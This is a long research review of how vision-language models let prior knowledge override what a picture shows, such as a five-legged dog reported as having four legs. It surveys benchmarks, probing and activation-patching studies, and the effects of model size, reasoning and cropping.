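(BLIP-2 is the largest version tested. Guessing would score 50% in the first column.)

A model can name what is in a picture and still fail to explain why it is strange. To explain a picture of Einstein holding a smartphone, it has to recognise him, know roughly when he lived and know that smartphones came later. A model that reports only "a man holding a smartphone" has described the picture correctly, so its prior hasn't overridden what the picture shows. BLIP-2 showed this pattern without training on the task. In a separate check, people accepted its captions for 49% of the strange pictures, but none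 of its explanations were acceptable.

A model may also notice that a picture is odd but misread what it shows. BLIP-2's caption for a picture of ice skates on a wooden floor places them on an ice rink. A model that made this mistake could still call the picture odd, explaining that nobody is wearing the skates on the ice. The trained BLIP-2 told strange pictures from normal ones 73% of the time, or about 46% after allowing for lucky guesses, but explained only 27%. The detection and explanation figures come from different sets of pictures, so the gap is only a hint that the model sometimes noticed the strangeness without identifying its cause.

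GPT-3's results help to separate the two faults. Its score rose from 33% to 68% when a human-written caption replaced BLIP-2's, so inaccurate or incomplete captions must have caused many of the failures. The remaining 27-point gap between GPT-3 and people could come from missing knowledge, poor reasoning or details that the caption left out, but not from misreading the picture, since GPT-3 had an accurate description.

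Bitton-Guetta and colleagues added more models in August 2023 and used GPT-4 to judge the explanations. LLaVA and InstructBLIP each scored 31%, and mPLUG-Owl scored 24%. Given a human-written caption, GPT-4 scored 69% and the much smaller Llama-2-7B scored 71%. The two probably don't have equally good common sense, so the captions or the marking may have limited both scores. When GPT-4 judged explanations that GPT-3 had written from human-written captions, it agreed with people in only 81% of cases.

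These scores are now out of date. In a late-2026 test by Vankadaru and DuTell, three leading models followed the picture in 90–95% of the conflicts measured on WHOOPS! scenes. But the models only had to complete a statement about the picture, so the test doesn't show how well they would explain what is odd about it.

The researchers also checked whether the captions were wrong because the pictures were artificial. They had BLIP-2 caption 100 sets of three pictures: a strange one, a normal generated version of it, and a similar photograph or drawing from the web. People accepted 89% of the captions for both kinds of ordinary picture but only 49% for the strange ones. In 40% of the sets, only the strange picture's caption was wrong. The skates example fits the definition of override, but other captions may have left out the odd detail, and the paper doesn't count the two kinds of error separately.

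Common-sense reasoning can also fail when nothing in the picture is strange. Kolari and colleagues asked 12 models to count objects by their properties, such as the number of breakable things in a room. Some questions added a hypothetical change, such as taking away two bedside lamps and counting what still needs electricity. The best model answered fewer than 40% correctly. In most of these questions the picture doesn't conflict with a prior, so failure to override one can't be the main reason for the errors. Weak counting may be.

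### What each fault predicts

Pictures of a chase can help tell these faults apart. In the normal picture a tiger chases a rabbit, and in the counter-intuitive one the rabbit chases the tiger. A general-knowledge question about which animal usually chases the other tests for missing common sense. The test for failed composition shows the model a brown dog chasing a white dog and asks it to choose between the captions "a brown dog chases a white dog" and "a white dog chases a brown dog".

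| Fault | Normal image | Counter-intuitive image | General-knowledge question | Swapped caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior override | Correct | "The tiger is chasing the rabbit" | Correct | Correct |
| Missing common sense | Correct | Correct, but the model can't explain why the scene is odd | Wrong or inconsistent | Correct |
| Failed composition, with guessing | Correct half the time | Correct half the time | Correct | Correct half the time |
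| Failed composition, with the prior filling the gap | Correct | "The tiger is chasing the rabbit" | Correct | Correct half the time |

The table assumes that each fault occurs alone and every time, but real models will have several faults to different degrees. The general-knowledge question can also mislead, as shown by the contradictory answers Zhou and colleagues got in ROME.

The first and last rows are identical in three of the four columns. A model that can't work out who is chasing whom may default to the usual answer, which looks like override on the normal picture, the strange picture and the general-knowledge question. Only the two-dog case distinguishes them, because the prior doesn't help there.

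### A rabbit chasing a tiger

The CAIT scenes of reversed actions combine both difficulties. Seven open models scored below half on them, but the case in the last row of the table would also produce such scores, and CAIT lacks the scenes with equally likely roles that could rule it out. Qwen3-VL-8B's own descriptions often contained the right roles, which is still the better evidence of override.

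A control with equally likely roles would allow a rough calculation. Suppose a model can read the roles in a share *r* of the dog scenes and guesses in the rest. The correction for guessing used earlier for yes-or-no tests then gives:

*r* = 2 × accuracy on dog scenes − 1

If the model is right about 80% of the dog scenes, then *r*, the share of scenes in which it can read the roles, is 60%. Suppose it can read the roles equally often when a rabbit chases a tiger, and gives the usual answer whenever it can't. It should then get 60% of these scenes right. If it scores 60% or more, failed composition, with the model falling back on the prior, is enough to explain its errors. If it scores only 35%, then in at least 25% of the scenes it could read the roles but gave the wrong answer, which is override.

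The calculation depends on the two kinds of scene being equally easy to read. Two dogs look more alike than a rabbit and a tiger, so a model might confuse the dogs more often, which would make *r* too low. A better control would use pairs of different animals that could plausibly chase each other, drawn in the same poses as the rabbit and the tiger. Each pair should appear in both directions, so that a preference for one animal or one position in the picture cancels out.

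Winoground's scoring doesn't make this distinction possible for its mixed cases. With the captions "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug", a model that always chose the more familiar scene would pick the same caption for both pictures and get a text score of zero. So would a model that ignored the pictures and preferred one caption for its wording. To separate the two, it would help to record which caption the model chose each time and how likely it rated each scene without a picture.

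### Whether the three abilities go together

None of the original papers on VLind-Bench, Winoground and WHOOPS! gives its models' scores on the other two tests, so they can't show how closely the three abilities are related. The papers also have few models in common. LLaVA and InstructBLIP appear in both the WHOOPS! and VLind-Bench results, but in different versions or with different measures, and neither is among the models tested in the 2022 Winoground paper.

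Even a high correlation across models would be hard to interpret, because a newer model may improve on all three tests for unrelated reasons. Comparing one model's errors across scenes would be more informative. If it misassigns roles between two equally likely candidates in scenes similar to those where it wrongly reports the usual chase, weak composition is probably contributing to both errors. If it assigns roles reliably except when the correct assignment is unlikely, the prior is the better explanation.

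## What happens inside the model when image and prior disagree

When a model says a five-legged dog has four legs, its answer doesn't show whether it failed to detect the fifth leg or detected it and still answered from its prior. To find out, researchers read the vectors the model computes before answering, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes too. They need access to these vectors, so most of the experiments use open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. The results may not hold for the leading commercial models.

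### Is the fifth leg lost?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. For a vector *x*, it computes

score = *w* · *x* + *k*

and answers "five" if the score is positive and "four" if it is negative. Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *k*, while the model itself stays the same. If the probe does well on new pictures, the vectors must contain something that distinguishes the two kinds of picture.

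Vo and colleagues trained such probes on 5,598 pictures of four-legged and five-legged mammals and tested them on 696 others. The model was a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, whose language model has 0.5 billion parameters. For comparison, they did the same with pictures of four and five plain rectangles.

| Source of the answer | Animals, whole picture | Animals, cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
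|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder | 95.26 | 95.98 | 99.42 |
| Probe after the connecting network | 91.24 | 93.39 | 98.41 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08 | 95.40 | 100.00 |
| The model itself | 49.71 | 41.95 | 65.52 |

(Per cent correct. Guessing would score 50.)

The probe identified the correct number of legs from the encoder's vectors 95.26% of the time, but the model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder registers the extra leg and the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge.

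The rectangles complicate this explanation, because the model did poorly on them too, even though they have no usual number. A probe on its last layer made no mistakes on them, so a large gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's can arise without any prior. The probe also had an advantage, because it was trained on thousands of labelled examples of this one distinction. And since the researchers made the five-legged animals by editing normal pictures, the probe may have learned to detect traces of the editing as well as the extra leg.

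A different method avoids the last two problems. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tried to redraw the pictures from the vectors at the image positions in the language model's last layer. They trained an image generator to do this only on ordinary photographs, so any bias in the generator should favour the usual number of legs. They then used it to redraw the VLMBias animals from the vectors of three small models that had failed almost every question about them. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 97.8% of pictures for Gemma-4-E2B and Qwen3.5-4B, and in 93.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

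The redrawn pictures kept the species, the pose and the main colours but lost fine texture. The method therefore provides little evidence about small details, such as a fourth stripe on a distant shoe. When a redrawn dog has five legs, it suggests that the model encoded the legs, but not that it encoded their number, because people counted them. A model could encode every leg and still count badly. Li and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in how models use the visual evidence, but that could mean weak counting as well as the prior overriding the image.

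The experiment also does not show that the information reached the answer. A model produces its answer from the vector at the last position in the sequence, after the picture and the question. The vectors at the image positions are not used after the last layer, so information about a fifth leg that is still present there may never have influenced the answer.

Another of Li and colleagues' experiments does suggest a difficulty specific to pictures. They gave six models the same odd fact either as a picture or as a sentence and told them to consider only that evidence. The models followed the sentence 73.9% of the time and the picture 45.7%, though the sentence is easier to use because it states the answer outright. When told to ignore the evidence, they succeeded about 69% of the time with either format. Without further training, the models favoured the picture for colour and size but favoured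 their priors for counts and weights.

### The answer layer by layer

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next word. These scores are called logits, and a higher logit means a more probable word. Early decoding applies the same conversion to an earlier layer:

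scores at layer *l* = *W* · norm(*h*)

Here *h* is the vector at the last position after layer *l*, "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies at the end, and *W* is the matrix that turns a vector into word scores. The result is the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

Golovanevsky and colleagues used this method to follow LLaVA-Next's answers about recoloured objects such as the blue strawberry. When they asked what colour most strawberries are, the probability of "red" rose in the middle to late layers, but "blue" overtook it in the final layers. When they asked about "this" strawberry, "blue" was already well ahead by the middle layers, and "red" later recovered only slightly.

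The researchers conclude that models start from the prior and switch to the picture later. This fits LLaVA-Next better than the other two models they tested. On "most" questions about colour, the leading answer changed at least once in 58% of LLaVA-Next's cases, but in only 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's. Janus-Pro's few changes were more often towards the usual colour than the pictured one. The pattern also appeared mainly on "most" questions, where the error is to follow the picture instead of the prior.

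Early decoding only reads the vectors, so the team also changed them. They took the average difference between the vectors for "this" questions and "most" questions and added it to the model's vectors over several layers. Adding it switched 90–94% of the targeted colour answers from the usual colour to the pictured one, while subtracting it switched only 46–57% the other way.

Li and colleagues found a similar control in their six models. When they told a model in words to use the picture and then to ignore it, it answered correctly both times for an average of 14.7% of scenes. When they gave no instruction and instead set a single learned direction in the model's vectors to one of two values, the average rose to 37.7%. A random direction gave 5.9%, so the effect depended on which direction they set.

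### A formula for clarity and prior strength

These experiments used questions that told the model which source to follow. Vankadaru and DuTell studied the more ordinary case, in which a model completes a statement about a picture that contradicts its prior. Their main measure is the margin, the logit of the answer the image supports minus the logit of the answer the prior supports. For the pirate with an eagle on his shoulder:

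margin = logit of "eagle" − logit of "parrot"

A positive margin favours the picture. The strength of the prior is the same comparison made without the picture, counted in the parrot's favour.

The researchers tested the study's eleven open models, which have eight different architectures, on about 400 conflicts each. Image-win rates ranged from 0.64 to 0.82. As a check, the researchers replaced the pictures with a blank grey image for three LLaVA models, and nearly all the image wins disappeared.

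They then blurred the pictures or added noise to them, and fitted this formula to each model's decisions:

logit P(image wins) = *a* × log(clarity) − *b* × (prior strength) + *c*

The "logit" of a probability *P* is log(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)), so a probability of 50% has a logit of 0. For a blur of width *σ* pixels, clarity is 1 ÷ (1 + *σ*²), so an unblurred picture has a clarity of 1 and a log clarity of 0. Prior strength is measured relative to the average, so a conflict with average prior strength has a value of 0. The weights *a* and *b* show how much each factor matters.

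For LLaVA-1.5, *a* is 0.31 and *b* is 0.22, and the image won 73.4% of the conflicts when it was clean. If that is the rate for a conflict of average prior strength, then *c* = log(0.734 ÷ 0.266) = 1.015. Now suppose someone blurs the picture with a width of 4 pixels. Its clarity falls to 1 ÷ 17, whose logarithm is −2.83, and the formula gives

logit P = 0.31 × (−2.83) − 0.22 × 0 + 1.015 = 0.14

which corresponds to a probability of 53%. The same calculation for weaker and stronger priors gives these values:

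| Picture | Prior 2 logits weaker than average | Average prior | Prior 2 logits stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81 | 73 | 64 |
| Blurred, *σ* = 4 | 64 | 53 | 42 |

(Predicted probability in per cent that the image wins.)

In this example, blurring the image has the same effect as strengthening the prior by four logits. The model is therefore as likely to answer according to a clear image when the prior is strong as it is to answer according to a blurred image when the prior is weak.

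Both weights were clearly above zero in ten of the eleven models, but in Gemma-3-12B the effect of the prior was uncertain. Letting the effect of blur depend on the strength of the prior did not improve the predictions. In the seven models with the most comparable blur settings, the heaviest blur lowered the image-win rate by 20 to 48 points whether the prior was weak, medium or strong.

There is also some direct evidence that the prior affects the decision. When the researchers made the usual answer more or less likely by adding words to a statement, the decisions of the three LLaVA models shifted as the formula predicted.

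Researchers must measure blur in the picture the model receives, after any resizing. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 pixels across, which removes most of the blur from a larger original. When the team blurred the full-size pictures instead, the weight for clarity was close to zero in LLaVA-1.5 and two other models that shrink their input this way.

### Why the formula predicts so little

The two factors have consistent effects, but they explain only 3–10% of the variation in whether the model follows the image or its prior. This variation is measured by deviance, which compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes on conflicts left out of the fitting. For LLaVA-1.5, the two factors together explain 9.3%, and the prior alone explains 6.2%. Given one conflict where the model followed the image and one where it followed the prior, the formula ranks them correctly 60–71% of the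 time, compared with 50% for guessing.

One reason is that the formula assigns the same clarity to every clean picture. An eagle that fills half the frame and one that is barely visible both count as fully clear, although they give the model very different amounts of evidence.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, had much more success by measuring the evidence separately for each picture. Their conflicts were between a picture and a written passage. For example, a passage describes a grey sky, the picture shows a blue one, and the question asks what colour the sky is. They asked each question with neither source, with only the passage, with only the picture and with both. Their formula is:

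*s* = *β*T × *e*T + *β*V × *e*V + *π*

Here *s* is the model's preference for the passage's answer over the picture's when it has both sources, and *π* is the same preference when it has neither. The terms *e*T and *e*V are how far the passage alone and the picture alone, respectively, shift that preference. All four are in logits. An ideal Bayesian observer, which combines independent evidence according to probability theory, would add the terms with both weights equal to 1. The models are "biased" observers because their weights differ from 1.

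Suppose the model has no prior preference, the passage shifts its preference by 3 towards grey, and the picture shifts it by 2 towards blue. With made-up weights of 0.6 for text and 0.8 for vision, *s* is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.2. The model answers "grey" even though it gives visual evidence more weight, because the passage supplied stronger evidence. Barua and colleagues use this difference between weight and strength of evidence to explain why some studies found that models favour text and others that they favour images.

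They fitted the weights on examples where at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict the models' preferences on new examples where both were degraded. The predictions accounted for 80–86% of the variation in these preferences in three models and 69% in Gemma-3-4B. A rule that always follows the more confident source accounted for only 45–61%, so the models seem to blend the two sources rather than choose one.

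These percentages are not directly comparable with the 3–10%, because Barua and colleagues predicted how strongly a model prefers an answer, while Vankadaru and DuTell predicted only which answer it prefers. The conflicts also differ, since a passage describing a grey sky is evidence in the prompt, whereas the expectation that pirates have parrots comes from training. The prior in Barua and colleagues' formula is a starting preference between two answers, which need not be strong or favour either source. Nobody has yet applied their method to pictures that contradict a strong prior.

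### Editing the object that contradicts the prior

In the pirate picture, the eagle is the only thing that conflicts with the prior. Vankadaru and DuTell used a segmentation program to outline such objects, then edited the object, everything else, or another area of the same size.

Blurring the object alone lowered the average margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits, depending on the model. Turning an equal area elsewhere grey changed it by at most 0.13 logits. In ten of the eleven models, editing the object had more effect than editing all the rest of the picture, whether the edit was blur, noise or removing colour. In the eleventh, Gemma-3-12B, this held for blur and noise but not for removing colour.

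The object's size also mattered. Shrinking it to half its width and height lowered the margin by 0.60 to 1.08 logits in the four models tested. Cutting it out and pasting it back at its original size made no difference, so the editing did not cause the drop. The effect of size may help explain why models so rarely noticed the extra ring on an Audi badge in VLMBias, although the researchers did not test those pictures.

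When the whole picture was heavily blurred, making only the object sharp again raised the image-win rate by 10 to 35 points in all nine models tested. Restoring an equal area elsewhere changed it little. Sharpening an object that was already clear did not help, so the improvement depended on restoring lost detail.

The result did not hold when the team asked the three LLaVA models yes-or-no questions about ordinary photographs. Removing colour from the object had about the same effect as removing it from everything else. The "prior" in that test was mostly a habit of answering "yes" or "no", so no single object contradicted it.

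### Where the evidence reaches the answer

To find out when the object's evidence reaches the answer, Vankadaru and DuTell used activation patching, which copies vectors from one run of a model into another. They ran each model on a colour picture and a greyscale copy, and kept the conflicts where removing the colour noticeably changed the margin. They then ran the colour picture again, replacing some of its vectors with those from the greyscale run.

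If replacing the vectors at the image positions in a group of layers lowers the margin as much as the greyscale picture did, the evidence must still have been at those positions in those layers. If replacing the vector at the last position lowers it that much instead, the evidence had already reached the position where the model produces its answer.

In the earliest layers, the whole effect came from the image positions. In late layers, most or all of it came from the last position. This shift is inevitable, because the picture enters at the image positions and the answer comes out at the last one, but the experiment shows where it happens. The point at which the two effects were equal ranged from 53% of the way through the layers in Llama-3.2 to 74% in Fuyu. In LLaVA-1.5 it was 58%, or about layer 19 of 32.

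Other experiments point to a similar region. Li and colleagues located the choice between picture and prior in the middle to upper layers of all six of their models, in a band of at most 12 layers. They had to fine-tune the models first, because the original versions followed both instructions too rarely for the method to work.

Early decoding also becomes informative at about this depth. At layer 20 of the LLaVA models, the difference between the two answers' scores predicted with 80–83% accuracy whether the model would follow the image or the prior, again compared with 50% for guessing.

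Vankadaru and DuTell repeated the patching with pictures that agreed with the prior. In all nine models they checked, the evidence reached the last position at about the same depth as it had with conflicting pictures. The models therefore seem to override the prior through the same route they use for every picture.

### Attention heads that favour the picture or the general fact

An attention head is a small component of a model layer that moves information from one position in the input to another. Vankadaru and DuTell used half of the conflicts to identify the 20 heads in each model that most raised the score of the answer supported by the image. On the other half, they replaced the output of each of these heads with its average output, which removes information specific to the picture.

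Replacing the 20 chosen heads turned 4–25% of image wins into prior wins in seven of the eight architectures, while replacing 20 random heads from the same layers changed at most 6.5%. In the eighth, Gemma-3, the chosen heads had almost no effect, but heads chosen by a different method had more effect than random ones. Most image wins survived in every architecture, so the 20 heads must be only part of the mechanism that lets the image win, or other heads can compensate for them.

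Strengthening the heads worked less reliably. When the researchers tripled the heads' contribution, 12–33% of the answers that had followed the prior switched to following the image in nine models. But on pictures from ViLP, the chosen heads did better than random ones in only five of the nine, and some answers that had followed the image no longer did.

Lietzow and colleagues got a much stronger result with their questions about what colour recoloured objects are "here" and "usually". They kept only the cases where the model answered both questions correctly, such as "blue" and "red" for the blue strawberry. Patching vectors between the two runs showed that 2.5–4.8% of the heads strongly influenced which answer the model gave. They then zeroed the output of the heads that promoted the switch.

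| Model | "Usually" answers that changed to the pictured colour | "Here" answers that changed to the usual colour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7 | 1.7 |

(Per cent.)

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the picture by default and need a small set of attention heads to answer from prior knowledge instead. But their "usually" question asked for the general fact, so "red" was the correct answer, and removing the heads made the models worse at answering the question. The result shows how a model answers from prior knowledge when the question asks for it, but not what happens when a model does so on a question about the picture. Removing these heads therefore might not help a model that miscounts a dog's legs.

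The contrast in the table also depends on how the researchers found the heads. They compared two questions about the same picture, which favours heads that respond to the question. When they kept the question fixed and compared normal with recoloured pictures, removing the heads found this way changed 1.8–40.6% of the "here" answers. So in at least some models, answers based on the picture can also depend on a small set of heads. The researchers suggest asking both questions about both pictures to separate the effect of the question from that of the conflict.

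In a repeat of the experiment on scenes from WHOOPS!, which involve more than colour, removing the heads changed 38–59% of the answers based on the prior and 4–14% of those based on the picture. All five models showed this difference, but with only 17 to 33 scenes per model, the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

The two studies' findings are compatible because they removed different heads. Models followed the prior more often when Vankadaru and DuTell removed heads that contribute the picture's answer, and followed the picture more often when Lietzow and colleagues removed heads that help retrieve the general fact. But the idea that models follow the picture by default fits colour better than number, because models in VLMBias usually gave the normal leg count even though the questions asked about the animal in the picture.

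### Information a probe can read but the model may not use

Decoding the right answer from a layer doesn't prove that the answer affects the model's output. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) asked three open models whether an object was present in an ordinary photograph, then used early decoding to examine 200 wrong answers from each. In 68–91% of these errors, the right answer had been the most probable word in at least one middle layer.

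Zhang then replaced vectors in the middle layers with vectors from other questions, to see whether the wrong answer would become right. Even the best single choice of layer and position corrected only 0 of 50 errors for LLaVA-1.5, 0 of 44 for Qwen2.5-VL and 1 of 50 for InternVL3. Replacing the output of one head at a time also failed in all 12,600 attempts on Qwen2.5-VL. The only clear exception was one head in InternVL3. Replacing its output corrected 13 of 50 errors, although the head itself did not encode "yes" or "no". Zhang concludes that the right answer in the middle layers does not drive the final one.

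The experiment's design doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Suppose a photograph contains a chair, but the model answers "no" when asked whether there is one. Zhang took the replacement vectors from a question the model had correctly answered "no", so that they couldn't correct the error just by carrying over the answer to that question. But vectors from a run that ended in "no" are unlikely to change the answer to "yes", so the replacement would probably have failed to correct the error even if the middle layers did determine the answer.

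Zhang's figures give a different reason to doubt early decoding. When the models wrongly said "no", a middle layer favoured "yes" in 95–100% of cases, but when they wrongly said "yes", a middle layer favoured "no" in fewer than 5%. Middle layers that lean towards "yes" for every photograph would produce the same pattern. If so, early decoding revealed a bias that happened to match the right answer, rather than knowledge of the picture that the model failed to use.

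The patching by Vankadaru and DuTell is better evidence that visual information affects the answer, because both runs used the same picture and question and differed only in colour. Vankadaru and DuTell also measured the change in the margin, which can detect an effect too small to change the answer. But they studied pictures that contradict a prior, while Zhang used ordinary photographs, so neither result shows whether visual information affects the answer for the other kind of picture.

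### How far the evidence reaches for a five-legged dog

The experiments suggest that when a model answers from its prior instead of the image, it has usually still registered the unusual detail, at least when that detail is large and clear. Visual evidence of the odd object influences the answer in the second half of the model, where it competes with the prior. The answer is more likely to match the image when the picture is clearer or the prior is weaker. The causal evidence for this account comes mainly from tests with colours and unexpected objects.

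For counts, where models do worst, the evidence traces the visual information less far through the model. A probe can detect the extra leg in the encoder, and an image generator can redraw it from the last layer, but neither method shows that a count of five reached the position where the model answers. The model may have counted correctly and still given the usual number, or it may never have counted.

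Activation patching could help decide between these explanations. Researchers would run the model on an image of a five-legged dog and on a copy with the extra leg painted out, then copy activation vectors from one run into the other. If the extra leg affected the last position but the model still answered "four", the prior would more likely be the cause. If the extra leg affected only the image positions, the model probably didn't count it. Running the same test on images of four and five rectangles would show how much of the difficulty remains when the objects have no usual number.

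## Whether size, reasoning, cropping, prompting or training reduces the override

A remedy for prior override should lead the model to give the right answer on altered pictures where it previously gave the usual one, without making it worse on normal pictures. Higher accuracy on altered pictures isn't enough to show this, because the model may be making fewer errors of other kinds. A lower bias rate isn't enough either, because the model may have replaced the usual answer with another wrong one.

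### Larger models

Chen and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL on CDH-Bench. Each size comes in an Instruct version and a Thinking version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Parameters | Instruct, normal | Instruct, altered | Thinking, normal | Thinking, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 80.83 | 36.17 | 92.17 | 53.17 |
| 4 billion | 90.50 | 43.17 | 93.83 | 51.17 |
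| 8 billion | 93.67 | 43.50 | 94.50 | 51.50 |
| 32 billion | 93.00 | 50.83 | 94.15 | 58.41 |

(Per cent correct, averaged over yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.)

Accuracy on altered pictures rose from 36.17% for the smallest Instruct model to 50.83% for the largest. Accuracy on normal pictures rose almost as much, so the gap between the two shrank only from 45 points to 42. On the multiple-choice questions for the 300 altered pictures, the smallest model gave 96 right answers and 150 usual ones, while the largest gave 138 right answers and 137 usual ones. A decline in other errors accounts for 29 of the 42 extra right answers. The number of usual answers didn't change between 8 and 32 billion parameters.

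Vo and colleagues found signs that larger models do worse on VLMBias. The bias rate rose from 59% to 72% between Mistral's smaller and larger Pixtral models, and from 53% to 68% between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Accuracy changed less consistently, falling from 16.6% to 13.9% for Qwen but rising from 12.2% to 13.6% for Pixtral.

On both CDH-Bench and VLMBias, larger models gave fewer wrong answers other than the usual one. In their place, they mostly gave right answers on CDH-Bench and usual answers on VLMBias. Perhaps the larger models knew more of the usual counts, or counted the ordinary parts more reliably while still missing the extra one. On PriVE-Bench, the larger Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models did 9–10 points better on altered pictures than the smaller ones, but Gemma-3-27B did 9 points worse than Gemma-3-12B.

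### Reasoning before the answer

The main CounterCount comparison and PriVE-Bench switched extended reasoning off, so their scores don't show how much it would have helped. In the Qwen3-VL comparison, the Thinking models did better than the Instruct models on altered pictures, by 17 points at 2 billion parameters and about 8 points at the other sizes. They also did better on normal pictures, by 11 points at 2 billion parameters and 1 to 3 points at the other sizes, so the gap between normal and altered pictures was 5 to 7 points smaller for the Thinking models. The two versions may also differ in training, so reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

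Reasoning reduced the number of usual answers by about a fifth in the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models, but hardly at all in the 8-billion-parameter model. At that size, the Thinking model got 24 more multiple-choice questions about altered pictures right than the Instruct model, but it gave the usual answer 134 times, compared with the Instruct model's 137. The largest Thinking model's score of 60.46% on these questions is probably too high. It implies that no more than 263 of the model's 300 answers were counted, and treating the rest as wrong would lower the score to 53%.

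One published answer shows how reasoning can fail. Asked about a hand with six fingers, the smallest Thinking model counted by listing the thumb, index, middle, ring and little fingers, a method that can only give five.

Reasoning seems to help more on some subjects than on others. On VLMBias's altered chess positions, the three reasoning models in the main test were right 27–44% of the time, compared with 9% for each of the two models without reasoning. On animal legs, all three reasoning models scored below 1%, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't use extended reasoning, scored 9.5%.

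Vo and colleagues also measured how the answers of o3, o4-mini and xAI's Grok-4 varied with the length of their reasoning. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. The bias rate kept falling, so the later drop in accuracy must come from wrong answers other than the biased ones. They conclude that overthinking harms accuracy.

The correlation doesn't show that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because the models chose how long to reason. Suppose a model writes 500 words about easy pictures and gets 90% of them right, and 5,000 words about hard pictures and gets 10% right. Accuracy falls with length even if the extra words do no harm, or help a little. The same objection applies to the initial rise in accuracy, since o3 used no reasoning on 36% of the questions, and these may differ from the rest. To measure the effect of length, researchers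 would have to ask the same questions about the same pictures with different limits on reasoning.

A model can also give different answers when it reasons about the same picture repeatedly. In *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer each multiple-choice question about CDH-Bench's altered pictures eight times. The share of questions with at least one right answer was 15–22 points higher with eight tries than with one. They take this as evidence that the models perceive the unusual detail, but with four options, varied guessing would also raise that share. Repetition alone doesn't solve the problem either, because someone still has to pick the right answer. When the picture showed a chair floating in mid-air, about seven in eight answers placed it on the floor, so a majority vote would have been wrong.

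### When cropping helps and when it hurts

Removing the background helped much more in VLMBias. For the animals and logos, Vo and colleagues isolated the object with a segmentation program, and for the drawn pictures they removed or changed the surroundings with code. The average accuracy of the five leading models rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

However, other errors rose from 7% to 27% of all answers, so about half of the decline in usual answers became right answers and the other half became different wrong ones. The models still counted poorly even when they relied less on the usual number. Cropping pictures to the legs reduced the small LLaVA-OneVision model's bias rate from 99% to 78%, but its accuracy fell too. These results are for altered pictures or a mixture of altered and normal ones. On normal pictures alone, removing the surroundings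 could lower accuracy, because recognising the subject gives the model the right number.

Vankadaru and DuTell found the opposite effect when they cropped their pictures of unexpected objects to the object that contradicts the prior. Image-win rates fell in eight of the nine models tested, and in seven of these the fall was statistically significant, at 4.5 to 13.4 points. Sharpening the object or increasing its contrast, at six levels, had effects ranging from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 0.8, and none of the gains was statistically significant. Enlarging the object didn't raise the margin either.

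The difference probably arises because the prior comes from the image in VLMBias and from the text in the pirate example. The VLMBias question refers to "this animal", so the model has to recognise a dog in the picture before it can expect four legs. Cropping out most of the dog removes that cue but keeps the legs. In the pirate example, the statement mentions the pirate's shoulder, so the words suggest a parrot however the picture is cropped. Cropping to the eagle removes only the pirate and the shoulder, which help show that the statement refers to the eagle. The eagle is also already easy to see, whereas the logo on a car is tiny and may be easier to identify in a closer view.

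A crop has to contain the object to reduce the override. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave the answer shown in the image, rather than the common-sense one, in 83–91% of conflicts when the crop was centred on the object, but in only 30–51% when a crop of the same size was placed at random.

### PriVE-Tools and the model's own tools

Sun and colleagues tested crops and enlarged views on all five domains of PriVE-Bench, in an extension called PriVE-Tools. They changed only the view of the picture, not the question or its scoring. They also tried showing the normal and altered pictures together, without telling the model which was which.

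| Model | Better view | Accuracy | Bias rate | Other answers | Both pictures: accuracy | Both pictures: bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Crop | +4.5 | −4.3 | −0.2 | +7.8 | −8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Zoom | +11.8 | −10.6 | −1.1 | +0.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Zoom | −1.4 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +10.1 | −18.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Crop | −2.2 | +2.9 | −0.7 | +9.5 | −14.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Zoom | +0.5 | −5.8 | +5.2 | +4.4 | −3.3 |
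| InternVL3.5-38B | Crop | −5.7 | −2.8 | +8.5 | +4.0 | −4.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Zoom | −5.2 | +6.6 | −1.5 | −8.0 | +6.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Zoom | −0.7 | +2.8 | −2.1 | +11.4 | −9.4 |

(Changes in percentage points compared with the altered picture alone.)

The two commercial models did better with a closer view, but five of the six open models did worse even with the better of the two views. Cropping lowered InternVL3.5-38B's bias rate but also its accuracy, because the model gave more answers that were neither correct nor biased. Crops helped most with common objects such as basketballs, where average accuracy rose by 4.4 points. For counting, even zoom, the more useful view, lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

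This result for counting seems to conflict with the gain in VLMBias, but PriVE-Bench states the usual fact in the prompt before the question, and cropping the image can't remove that expectation. The test also made the task easier by centring the views on targets the researchers had already located. A model working alone would have to find them itself.

Showing the odd picture alongside its normal counterpart helped seven of the eight models, although questions about whether an object was present became harder. This is useful for diagnosis but seldom possible in practice, because a user with an odd photograph won't have a matching normal one.

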